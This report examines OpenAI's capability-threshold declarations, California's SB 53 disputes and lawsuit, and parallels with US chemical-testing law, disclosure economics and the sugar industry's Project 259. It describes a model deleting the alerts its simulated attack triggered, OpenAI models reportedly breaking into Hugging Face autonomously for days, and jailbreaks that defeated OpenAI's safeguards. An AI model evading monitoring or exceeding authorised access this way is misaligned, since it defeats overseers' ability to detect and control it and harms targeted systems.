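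GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It tests models for each skill. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency.

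GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than that model on professional hacking challenges. On CVE-Bench, the consistency test, it broke into web applications in 90% of attempts, up from 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gain amounts to about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The model improved more clearly on simulated networks, where it succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. In one, it found a stray key in a log and used it to delete the alerts its attack had set off. But it solved none of a separate set of challenges from the security company Irregular, which required planning attacks in several stages.

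OpenAI regards high scores on all three of its tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. As one would expect from a cautious developer, it treated the model as High because it could not be certain, even though it could have ruled the threshold out by citing Irregular's result and the three scenarios that the model failed.

The safeguards were another two-stage monitor, training to refuse harmful requests, and penalties for accounts that misused the model. People who often made risky requests had to verify their identity to keep full access, and OpenAI sent some of their traffic to a weaker model. On a deliberately difficult test set, only about a quarter of the answers the monitor flagged belonged in the restricted categories, so security professionals could expect a fair number of false alarms. According to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, OpenAI did not offer the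 model through its API at launch, but it reached the coding tools Cursor, GitHub and VS Code only four days later.

These protections had known gaps. The UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to write a single message that defeated them. With up to 200 tries per question, it got prohibited answers to 78% of test questions. OpenAI's own testers found six complete jailbreaks. The company still concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, partly because it expected to detect and ban people who got past them. OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, which makes it easier for the company to declare that a model has reached a threshold.

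### Astra and the July break-in

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI had concluded that Astra had the dangerous abilities, so the declaration was more than a precaution. The burden on OpenAI was also much greater than in February, because it included the pauses in training and the more expensive monitoring. OpenAI also restricted Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

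OpenAI may have reached this finding late. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July and that several safety specialists thought those models already met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said this followed from a plain reading. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions on the point and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

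OpenAI's framework defines Critical in two ways. A model qualifies if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Johnston conceded that the July models might not have met the first definition, because the severity of the flaws they exploited is unclear. The second definition doesn't mention severity. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack was not novel or that the target was not hardened, but it made neither argument to Nolan.

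The rating mattered because OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had set adequate standards for safeguards. A company that finishes those standards before it rates a model Critical never has to halt. This gives it a legitimate reason to prepare early, but also a reason to delay the rating until the standards are ready.

### Whether declaring danger can pay

A developer might gain from declaring its model dangerous, which would make such declarations weaker evidence of caution. Leicht makes this argument about evaluations in general in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. A finding that a model could help hackers also suggests to investors and customers that the model is very capable. Developers can amplify such findings by choosing what to feature in a system card and which outside testers get access. Leicht, writing when o1 was new, adds that alarming results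 often had no effect on whether or how a company released the model, so a developer could often get the attention without delaying or changing the release.

The launch of GPT-5.3-Codex partly fits this account. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) covered both the company's apparent lead in AI programming and the model's unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the High rating. On the same day, OpenAI opened a program that gives vetted security professionals greater access, and the British and American government testing bodies had tested the model before release. All of this could help a company win business from governments and large firms. A reputation for candour is also valuable, especially to a company that wants a say in how governments regulate it.

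But the benefits don't show that OpenAI declared the threshold to get them. The company could have advertised the same test scores without giving the model a rating that brought identity checks and a monitor with many false alarms. Publicity is an even weaker explanation for the Astra finding, given the pauses in training. It is more plausible that OpenAI wanted to repair its reputation, since the Hugging Face attack had already shown the public what its models could do.

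A few kinds of evidence could help show whether OpenAI declares that a model has crossed a threshold out of caution or for publicity. If OpenAI published the test results that would count as a crossing before it ran the tests, outsiders could see whether it declares every crossing or only those that make good news. Internal records could show whether the safety team or the marketing team first proposed a rating, and whether anyone tried to change it. The most useful cases are findings that would require expensive safeguards and attract little attention, because a company seeking publicity has no reason to declare them.

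Leicht proposes that evaluations end in a clear recommendation, ranging from releasing the model without limits to not releasing it. The evaluators or a neutral body could make the recommendation. This would help clarify developers' motives, because a developer that publicised an alarming result but ignored the accompanying advice would be easy to identify.

### What SB 53 requires

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the law requires the developers it covers to publish a detailed safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

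A large developer must also follow the framework it publishes and may not make misleading statements about its compliance. The developer chooses the terms, including the thresholds and safeguards, and may revise them. Johnston describes these requirements as a very low floor. Penalties scale with severity, up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 itself defines a catastrophic risk as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers much larger harms, affecting thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the law's lower figures.

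### The missing safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first allegation within days of the GPT-5.3-Codex launch. It said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without one of the safeguards that OpenAI's framework lists for models that are High in cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). That safeguard is meant to protect against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers, sabotages their work or pursues aims they did not intend.

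OpenAI replied that the safeguard was not required because the duty applies only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed the result. OpenAI acknowledged that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card.

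The relevant table in the Preparedness Framework describes the risk in one column and lists the safeguards in another. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risk column. The safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

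OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which could mean that a safeguard applies only when the corresponding risk is present. At least one outsider was also unsure about the wording long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating but qualifies this with "probably". On balance, the text favours the Midas Project, because if OpenAI had wanted the duty to cover only autonomous models, it could easily have said so beside the duty.

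In practice, the two readings differ mainly when nobody knows whether the model can act autonomously. The framework lists arguments a company can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, and one is that the model can't act autonomously. So even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement with a documented case that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, subject to review by its Safety Advisory Group. On that reading, OpenAI needs the safeguards unless it can show that the model lacks autonomy, while on OpenAI's reading it needs them only if it finds that the model has autonomy.

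OpenAI was poorly placed to settle the question. It wrote in the system card, "We do not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy," and said it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work on a computer's command line. It monitored internal use of the model only by reviewing activity afterwards, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards.

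The evidence on whether the model had long-range autonomy was mixed. OpenAI thought its performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw it keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. But OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is demanding and includes manipulating people when an attack requires it. The model also failed all of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, which is evidence that it had not reached that level.

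OpenAI treated two uncertainties about the same model in opposite ways. It applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out High cyber ability, but when it could not properly measure long-range autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply safeguards. The work the safeguards required may explain the difference, since OpenAI had built its cyber protections over several months but was still developing the ones for internal use. Publicity doesn't explain it well, because OpenAI was advertising the model's skill at "long-running tasks" and a formal finding of autonomy would have been good publicity.

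OpenAI also had time to clarify the framework's wording before SB 53 took effect in January, or at least before it released the model that the wording applied to. In November 2025, it predicted in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card that its models would reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future". The system card says OpenAI had only recently noticed the ambiguity, which would make its failure to clarify the wording an oversight.

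The July attack on Hugging Face revived the argument. The attacking models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already treating as High in cybersecurity, and they reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. By July, the condition that OpenAI said was missing in February appears to have been met, though the attack doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older and weaker model.

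### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework that SB 53 requires. It is also a public summary of the company's framework under the European Union's Code of Practice. The document covers four kinds of risk, including loss of control, which OpenAI defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Risk tiers from 1 to 3 describe increasingly dangerous abilities.

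The Midas Project complained in September that OpenAI had not assigned any tiers since then. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) lists the three releases concerned: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, but the system cards had no sections for the four categories in the newer document.

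How much this omission hid from readers depends on the category.

| Risk category | Tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* | Closest match in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical in cybersecurity |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Tiers 2 and 3 repeat High and Critical in biology and chemistry |
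| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | AI self-improvement, which covers only part of the risk |

A reader who knew that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity could infer that it belonged in Tier 3, so the omission was mostly a technicality for the first two categories. OpenAI had defined no tiers for harmful manipulation. The omission was serious for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no rating from which a reader could infer the tier.

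The strength of the allegation also depends on what OpenAI promised. OpenAI says it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which allows exceptions. Elsewhere in the document, it states without qualification that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It also says it publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches, but it doesn't promise to publish the tier.

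The text therefore does not fully support the claim that OpenAI had to publish a tier for every category. A narrower complaint about loss of control is harder to answer. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks and publishes details of its assessments, but the Midas Project found no such assessment in the three system cards. OpenAI might have published the details elsewhere, or it might argue that its tests of AI self-improvement cover loss of control well enough, but it made neither argument in the replies that Forlini quotes.

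OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explained how its practices fit particular regulatory requirements. Under SB 53, however, OpenAI must also follow the newer framework.

The missing assessment would have been informative in the summer of 2026. One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 is a model that can "identify and exploit gaps in monitoring systems". Tier 2 also requires a model to evade detection reliably under several kinds of evaluation, so the models that attacked Hugging Face in July might not have reached it, but an assessment would have had to address whether they did.

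### What California has done

In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating OpenAI. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents. His department said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards since the attack (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

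California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state's claims include public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

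Claims of this kind don't have to rely on a developer's own promises. The state can argue that OpenAI's conduct was dangerous even if neither framework prohibited it. The subpoena and the lawsuit both centre on security incidents, so they may not test the Midas Project's two allegations.

The lawsuit could also affect developers' willingness to declare a threshold. Bonta's office blames the attack on OpenAI's "choice to test models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. If a court accepts that kind of argument, a developer's finding that its model is dangerous could be used as evidence against it whenever something goes wrong, so developers might prefer not to make such findings. However, the state objects to how OpenAI ran the test, not to the testing itself, and a company that declared the danger and contained the model properly would have a good defence.

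### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A regulator can enforce a company's promise only if it can show that the company broke that promise. The September allegation was possible because OpenAI had written down risk tiers for loss of control. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider" such risks, the Midas Project would have had little to complain about. In the February dispute, ambiguous wording gave OpenAI a defence that clear wording would have removed. Both cases suggest that a company's lawyers have good reason to prefer vague wording.

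OpenAI's legal commitments became looser in one respect between the two allegations. In February, OpenAI and its critics were arguing over the Preparedness Framework, which requires a halt at the Critical threshold and misalignment safeguards for some internal use. The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains neither promise. It says OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable and "may" seek advice from outside experts. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which it says can go beyond legal requirements. It also says the two documents together describe its practices, so a court might still hold it to both. But if only the newer document is binding, OpenAI could abandon some of its strictest promises without breaking SB 53.

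This doesn't show that OpenAI wrote the new document to escape the old promises. OpenAI also had to satisfy European rules, and using one document for both is sensible. The new document is also more specific in places. Its tiers for loss of control describe levels of deception and autonomy for which the Preparedness Framework has no thresholds. OpenAI also wrote loosely when its framework was voluntary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 piece in the newsletter ailabwatch, argued that the voluntary version "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

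Some features of SB 53 discourage vagueness. A company must publish its framework, so critics can compare it with competitors' frameworks and with the company's conduct. The ban on misleading statements makes it risky to hide a weak promise behind confident claims about safety. A company may also revise its framework, so it can correct a promise it no longer intends to keep. OpenAI says it will publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. Open revision is better than silent non-compliance, but it means the law offers little protection against a company that weakens its promises before breaking them.

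The penalties are too small to make much difference on their own. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, OpenAI would face at most $3 million in fines, which is probably far less than the cost of delaying a major model. Larger fines alone would make the problem worse, because companies would pay more for breaking a precise promise.

Lawmakers could change the incentive by setting a rule for how unclear commitments are interpreted. In contract disputes, courts often interpret ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it. Under a similar rule for safety frameworks, OpenAI would have needed the misalignment safeguard in February unless it had clearly written the autonomy condition into the duty. A law could also require developers to state in their frameworks what happens when they can't measure a capability. Under either rule, developers could still choose modest commitments,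 but they would have to write them plainly enough for outsiders to judge how much they require.

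## United States chemical law and the reward for not testing

A company has a reason not to investigate whether its products are dangerous if the findings can be used against it in court. Chemical manufacturers in the United States have long faced this incentive, and the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 did little to remove it. The law required manufacturers to report evidence that a chemical was dangerous, but for most chemicals it did not require them to gather such evidence.

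### A duty to report without a duty to test

Under section 8(e) of the act, a company must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk, so a company with no studies has nothing to report. Some AI developers' frameworks are similar, because their safeguards apply only once the developer determines that a model is over a threshold.

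EPA could require tests under section 4 only after finding that the existing data were inadequate and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or would reach people or the environment in large quantities. To make the risk finding, EPA already needed some evidence of danger, which was what the tests were meant to provide. The exposure finding didn't require such evidence, but EPA still had to go through a slow formal procedure.

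In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes the resulting incentive not to test. She argues that a company that reported a bad result could expect lengthy proceedings about restricting its product or a demand for more tests, while a company that had never tested would probably escape the regulator's attention.

Companies had to notify EPA before manufacturing a new chemical, and the notice had to include any safety results they had. A 1983 government study that Wagner cites found that only about 17% of these notices contained any information on long-term effects. By then, EPA had required tests for 4% of new chemicals. For the rest, it often had to judge a chemical by how closely its structure resembled that of known poisons.

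Progress was no faster with chemicals already on the market. EPA has put the number of existing chemicals on its inventory at more than 70,000. According to a government audit that Wagner cites, by 1989, thirteen years after the act, companies had sent EPA full test results for only six of them, and the agency had not finished reviewing any. The government also ran its own animal tests for cancer, but each study took six to eight years, and by 1987 it had covered only 308 substances.

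In 1984, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, estimated how many chemicals had no toxicity information. Wagner reproduces its figures.

| Category | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|
| Drugs and other ingredients of medicines | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 38% |
| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 78% |
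| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 76% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 82% |

The gaps were smallest for drugs and pesticides, which manufacturers generally have to test before selling. The legal requirement may not fully explain this, because companies would probably test a medicine more than an industrial solvent even if no law required it. The figures for other chemicals are more revealing, since companies had tested those made in large volumes no more often than the rest, even though more people were likely to come into contact with them. Wagner considered the study still largely up to date in 1997, and the Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that basic safety facts were still missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce.

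### Companies that had the studies

Some of this missing information existed in company files. In 1991, EPA offered a Compliance Audit Program in which companies would search their records for studies they should have reported under section 8(e). A company that joined paid a fixed penalty for each late study, up to a total of $1 million, instead of risking ordinary penalties of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. Companies handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports.

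The response shows that companies had done far more research than EPA knew about, but not that they had hidden 10,000 serious dangers. Once a company reached the cap, reporting extra studies cost it nothing, so it had good reason to include doubtful cases. The rule was also unclear. EPA had never issued regulations explaining when evidence became reportable, and it published a reporting guide only while the program was under way, as EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modifications* announced.

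The best-known case of alleged concealment involved PFOA, a chemical DuPont used to make Teflon. EPA accused the company of failing to report that PFOA had passed from at least one pregnant employee to her fetus, which DuPont had learned in 1981, and that the chemical had reached drinking water near its West Virginia plant. In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million, including a $10.25 million civil penalty, without admitting it had broken the law. EPA called the penalty the largest of its kind it had ever obtained.

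If DuPont had never taken the blood samples, it would have had nothing to report about the fetus and could not have violated section 8(e) on that point. Concealing results and avoiding tests also call for different remedies. An inspector can find a hidden study, or an employee can leak it, but only if someone ran the study. More enforcement of a reporting rule therefore works only against concealment, and it may encourage a company to stop testing.

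### What changed in 2016

Congress partly fixed this problem when it amended TSCA in 2016. EPA can now require tests when it needs the results to set priorities or assess a chemical's risk, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It can do so by order, which is faster than making a formal rule. EPA must also reach its own conclusion about a new chemical before a company may manufacture it. Previously, production could begin if EPA had not acted within the review period.

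EPA uses test orders, which are quicker, more than test rules. The planning figures for its *Fees for the Administration of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) are 14 test orders a year and one test rule every three years, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Releases Final TSCA Fees Rule*. That is a large increase on the early record, but EPA counts between 3,000 and 4,000 chemicals that companies make in volumes above a million pounds a year. If each order covered one chemical, EPA would need more than two centuries to cover them all, though many already have some data.

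Companies still don't have to submit a minimum set of safety tests with a new chemical, and EPA still has to justify its orders for testing. In 2024, a federal appeals court struck down an order to test an industrial chemical on birds because EPA had not supported it with adequate evidence. The reform made it easier for EPA to order tests, but a manufacturer that receives no order can still choose to know very little about the safety of its chemical.

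### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Before the reform, Steven Shavell had pointed out in a 1994 paper that people have more reason to gather information if they can keep bad news to themselves. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) asked whether the additional testing could leave society better off, even though companies would hide some of the results.

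In Polinsky and Shavell's model, each firm sells a different product and doesn't initially know how much harm it will cause. The firm can pay for a test that reveals the expected harm exactly. Customers know how risks vary across products in general, but can't see whether a particular firm has tested. They buy less when they expect more harm. A firm can prove a good result to them, and the government can at least sometimes catch a firm that hides a bad one. The analysis begins with firms that are not liable for the harm.

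If the law requires firms to disclose what they know, a good test result raises a firm's profit and a bad one lowers it. Testing still has some value, because a firm that knows its risk can choose a better price. If π(*h*) is the profit when customers expect harm *h*, the test is worth E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]), which is the average profit with known risks minus the profit at the average risk.

Without the duty, a firm publishes good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Customers grow suspicious of silence, but they can't treat it as proof of danger because some silent firms never tested. A firm that knows its product is risky can therefore pass as one that doesn't know. If *H* is the harm customers expect from a silent firm, the test is worth the expected value of π(*h*) − π(*H*), counting only results better than *H*.

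An invented example illustrates the difference. Harm is either 2 or 6, with equal probability, and a firm's profit is (10 − expected harm)². Testing costs 5 for half of the firms and 30 for the others.

| | Duty to disclose | No duty |
|---|---|---|
| Harm customers expect from a silent firm | 4 | 4.67 |
| Profit without a test | 36 | 28.4 |
| Profit after a good result | 64 | 64 |
| Profit after a bad result | 16 | 28.4 |
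| Value of testing | 4 | 17.8 |

When firms must disclose their test results, none of them test, because even the cheap test costs more than it is worth to them. Half of them test if there is no such duty, because they can hide a bad result and because customers are wary of firms that report no results, which makes staying untested less attractive.

More testing doesn't always make society better off. If demand falls in a straight line as price rises, profits plus customers' gains and losses, minus the cost of tests, come to 54 per firm with the duty to disclose and 53.5 without it. If nine firms in ten could test for 5, the figure without the duty would be 54.4, so voluntary disclosure would be slightly better. Polinsky and Shavell also show that either system can be better, but they could not find a simple rule for when each is.

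Voluntary disclosure can be the better rule because more firms discover that their products are safe and tell their customers. This advantage has limited relevance to dangerous chemicals or AI models, where testing is mainly meant to find the dangerous ones. The economic model also covers only harm to customers. A chemical can injure people who live near the factory, and a biological weapon could kill people who never used the AI model that helped make it. These people can't protect themselves by refusing to buy the product.

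Strict liability changes the result, but a negligence rule does not. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts set this standard correctly, so firms meet it and pay nothing, and disclosure has the same effects as it does without liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk, so it no longer matters whether disclosure is mandatory. The firm still wants to know its own future liability to set its price. It may test too little or too much, but it no longer has a reason to avoid learning bad news.

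A duty to test would solve the problem if regulators could specify the right tests. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this, and give two examples. Bicycle manufacturers had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not have to test how long the cables would last. Mattress manufacturers had to test for resistance to 30 minutes of flame, but not for poisonous smoke. A company can comply with such a rule and still not know about an important danger.

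TSCA differs from the model because Section 8(e) requires companies to inform the regulator, and a bad result often harms them mainly through new restrictions or lawsuits rather than lost customers. The model also assumes that the government can detect hidden results. The audit program suggests that EPA often couldn't before 1991, so companies could test and keep quiet much as they would under voluntary disclosure. The duty to report may therefore have discouraged less research than the model predicts.

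### Wagner's case against liability law

Polinsky and Shavell's result for strict liability depends on victims being able to collect damages. Wagner argues that victims of toxic chemicals usually can't, because they have to prove what caused their illness. A person who develops cancer decades after exposure must show that the product more likely than not caused it, which requires scientific studies. The manufacturer is best placed to run those studies, and if it doesn't, probably nobody will, and the victim will have no case.

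Wagner separates questions that science can't answer from those that nobody has bothered to answer. Showing with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, for example, would take about six million rodents, which no manufacturer could reasonably test. But one or two laboratory tests can provide a basic screening, and courts make victims bear the consequences when nobody has run even those.

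A manufacturer that does test gets little legal protection. Only some courts excuse a company whose research was as good as the science of the time allowed, and the victim usually chooses where to sue. If a court decides that the testing fell slightly short, the company loses this defense and its own studies become evidence against it. Testing a chemical for cancer also cost $2 million to $4 million by the mid-1990s. Wagner concludes that manufacturers rationally choose ignorance, as the AI developer in the invented cost example would.

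Other scholars expected liability to have the opposite effect. In 1992, Shavell argued that strict liability would lead companies to obtain the right amount of information about risk. Wagner replies that this assumes victims have some other source of evidence. Gerald Boston argued that if courts demanded rigorous scientific proof in cases of mass exposure, companies would invest in safety research to match the risks. Wagner objects that Boston offered no support for this, and it is hard to see why a company would pay for evidence its opponents lack.

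A better objection is that Wagner's data can't show how much of the ignorance is due to liability law. She treats the shortage of tests as confirmation that companies rationally avoid them, but she also describes several other causes. Tests are expensive, competitors can use the results for free, customers tend to assume that products are safe anyway, and managers may change jobs before any harm appears. Wagner found no earlier study that had measured the effect of liability rules on testing for long-term harm. Her argument establishes that companies have a strong incentive not to test, but the effect of that incentive on their conduct remains uncertain.

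Wagner limits the argument to delayed harms, since people can more easily trace an immediate injury to a product. The argument also holds only when the manufacturer expects nobody else to do the research. An AI developer therefore has less reason to stay ignorant about a released model, which outsiders can test, than about one that only the developer can use.

Wagner (2004) later extended the argument beyond the courts. She argues that environmental laws penalize companies for assessing their own harms by imposing more regulation on those that do. She adds that companies with a lot at stake will try to discredit public research. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes that liability rules should require companies to investigate widespread harms they have deliberately avoided learning about. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy",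 which would use lawsuits to produce the missing research.

### The sugar industry's Project 259

A company or trade group can have a motive to avoid a result even when no law would make it report one. In 1968, the Sugar Research Foundation, an American industry group, began funding a rat study at the University of Birmingham in England. The study, called Project 259, compared the effects of sugar and starch and ended two years later without published results. TSCA did not yet exist, and it doesn't cover food.

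*Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reconstructed the project from internal documents. The lead researcher, W.F.R. Pover, raised rats without gut bacteria and fed some of them a high-sugar diet. The sugar-fed rats' levels of triglycerides, blood fats associated with heart disease, fell sharply compared with those of rats on a basic diet. Pover planned to give the same rats bacteria and feed them sugar again. If their triglycerides then rose, he would have shown that gut bacteria help turn sugar into these fats.

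An earlier experiment had also produced an unwelcome result. Rats on the sugar diet had less of a substance in their urine that inhibits the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than rats on the basic diet. Other researchers had linked high levels of the enzyme to bladder cancer. This was only indirect evidence about cancer, but it came at a bad time for the industry. Under a 1958 law, evidence that a food caused cancer in animals was grounds for removing it from the government's list of foods recognized as safe. In October 1969, regulators removed cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners, from the list because of bladder tumors in rats.

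Pover reported his main result in August 1970 and needed about three more months of funding. In September, the foundation's vice president of research, John Hickson, told industry executives that the project's value was "nil", and the foundation declined to extend it. The foundation had spent $29,304 on the project over 27 months. At that average rate, another twelve weeks would have cost about $3,000.

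Kearns and colleagues conclude that the foundation probably stopped the study to keep damaging results from becoming public. The Sugar Association (2017), the industry's trade group, replied that this was speculation. According to its records, the project was late and over budget, and the foundation was reorganizing at the time. It also said the British Nutrition Foundation had been expected to continue the work, but it didn't know why this never happened. The association's president, Courtney Gaine, complained that the researchers had never contacted her and said she would have let them see the archive, according to *Sugar industry withheld possible evidence of cancer link 50 years ago* (Carey, 2017).

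The researchers' own account gives the reply some support, since it mentions equipment delays and places Hickson's review during the reorganization. Gaine also pointed out that some of the research money came from known critics of sugar. But a delay and a budget overrun don't fully explain why a sponsor would give up when the study needed only about three more months, especially as the sponsor's representatives had found the first results, in 1969, "of particular interest". Kearns and colleagues say they don't know why the results never appeared, and the documents they describe contain no order to stop the study because of unfavorable findings.

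The researchers' earlier work on the industry is also disputed. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) reports that two historians found no "smoking gun" showing that industry-funded research at Harvard had derailed dietary policy. In *The sugar industry’s influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) replied that the historians had relied on news coverage instead of the researchers' peer-reviewed papers. This dispute concerns a different project, so it doesn't settle what happened to Pover's study.

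In The Verge's *How the sugar industry tried to hide the health effects*, the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle took a simpler view, asking why an industry would pay for research against its own interests. In the economists' model, a sponsor that can keep bad results secret should be more willing to pay for tests, and the foundation did pay for most of this one. But it had hired a university scientist who might publish, so it couldn't be sure it could keep a finished study secret. It had also seen interim results. A sponsor in that position can stop the study early, when it has reason to worry but too little evidence for anyone to say it knew of a harm.

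### How organizations benefit from not knowing

The sociologist Linsey McGoey has studied such cases as a general feature of organizations, most fully in *The Unknowers* (2019). She treats ignorance as a resource that organizations can use to deny responsibility after a disaster or to defend their authority. Experts are especially useful for this, because if the people best placed to know about a danger say they were unaware of it, everyone else in the organization has an excuse. A chemical company's toxicologist, for example, can truthfully say there is no evidence of harm if nobody has looked for any.

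An organization can stay ignorant without anyone ordering it to. George Eads and Peter Reuter studied nine companies and found that many people shared the work of designing a product, each with reasons to get it to market. Some managers wrongly assumed that someone else had tested it for safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that Japan's nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Serious safety problems persisted even though formal procedures were in place.

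McGoey's account is limited as a guide to motive because an organization can benefit from ignorance it never intended. The managers in Eads and Reuter's study may simply have been confused about whose job it was to test. An organization's response to learning of a gap it could easily fill is more likely to provide evidence of intent. If it merely overlooked a test, it should be willing to run it once someone points out the gap. If it refuses, it needs a reason that outsiders can check. The sugar foundation's delays and budget overrun are such reasons, though not very strong ones.

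## Experiments in which people and AI models may choose not to know

A company that skips a safety test can usually blame cost or delay. Economists have removed those excuses in laboratory experiments by offering people free information about whether their choices hurt someone else and counting how many decline it.

### Declining to look

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants, called dictators, to choose between two ways of paying themselves and an anonymous partner. Option A gave the dictator $6 and the partner $1, while option B gave them $5 each. When dictators could see both people's payments, 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that their partner would get $4 more.

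In another version, the dictator still got $6 from A and $5 from B but didn't know which of two equally likely sets of payments applied to the partner.

| | If interests conflict | If interests align |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Dictator $6, partner $1 | Dictator $6, partner $5 |
| Option B | Dictator $5, partner $5 | Dictator $5, partner $1 |

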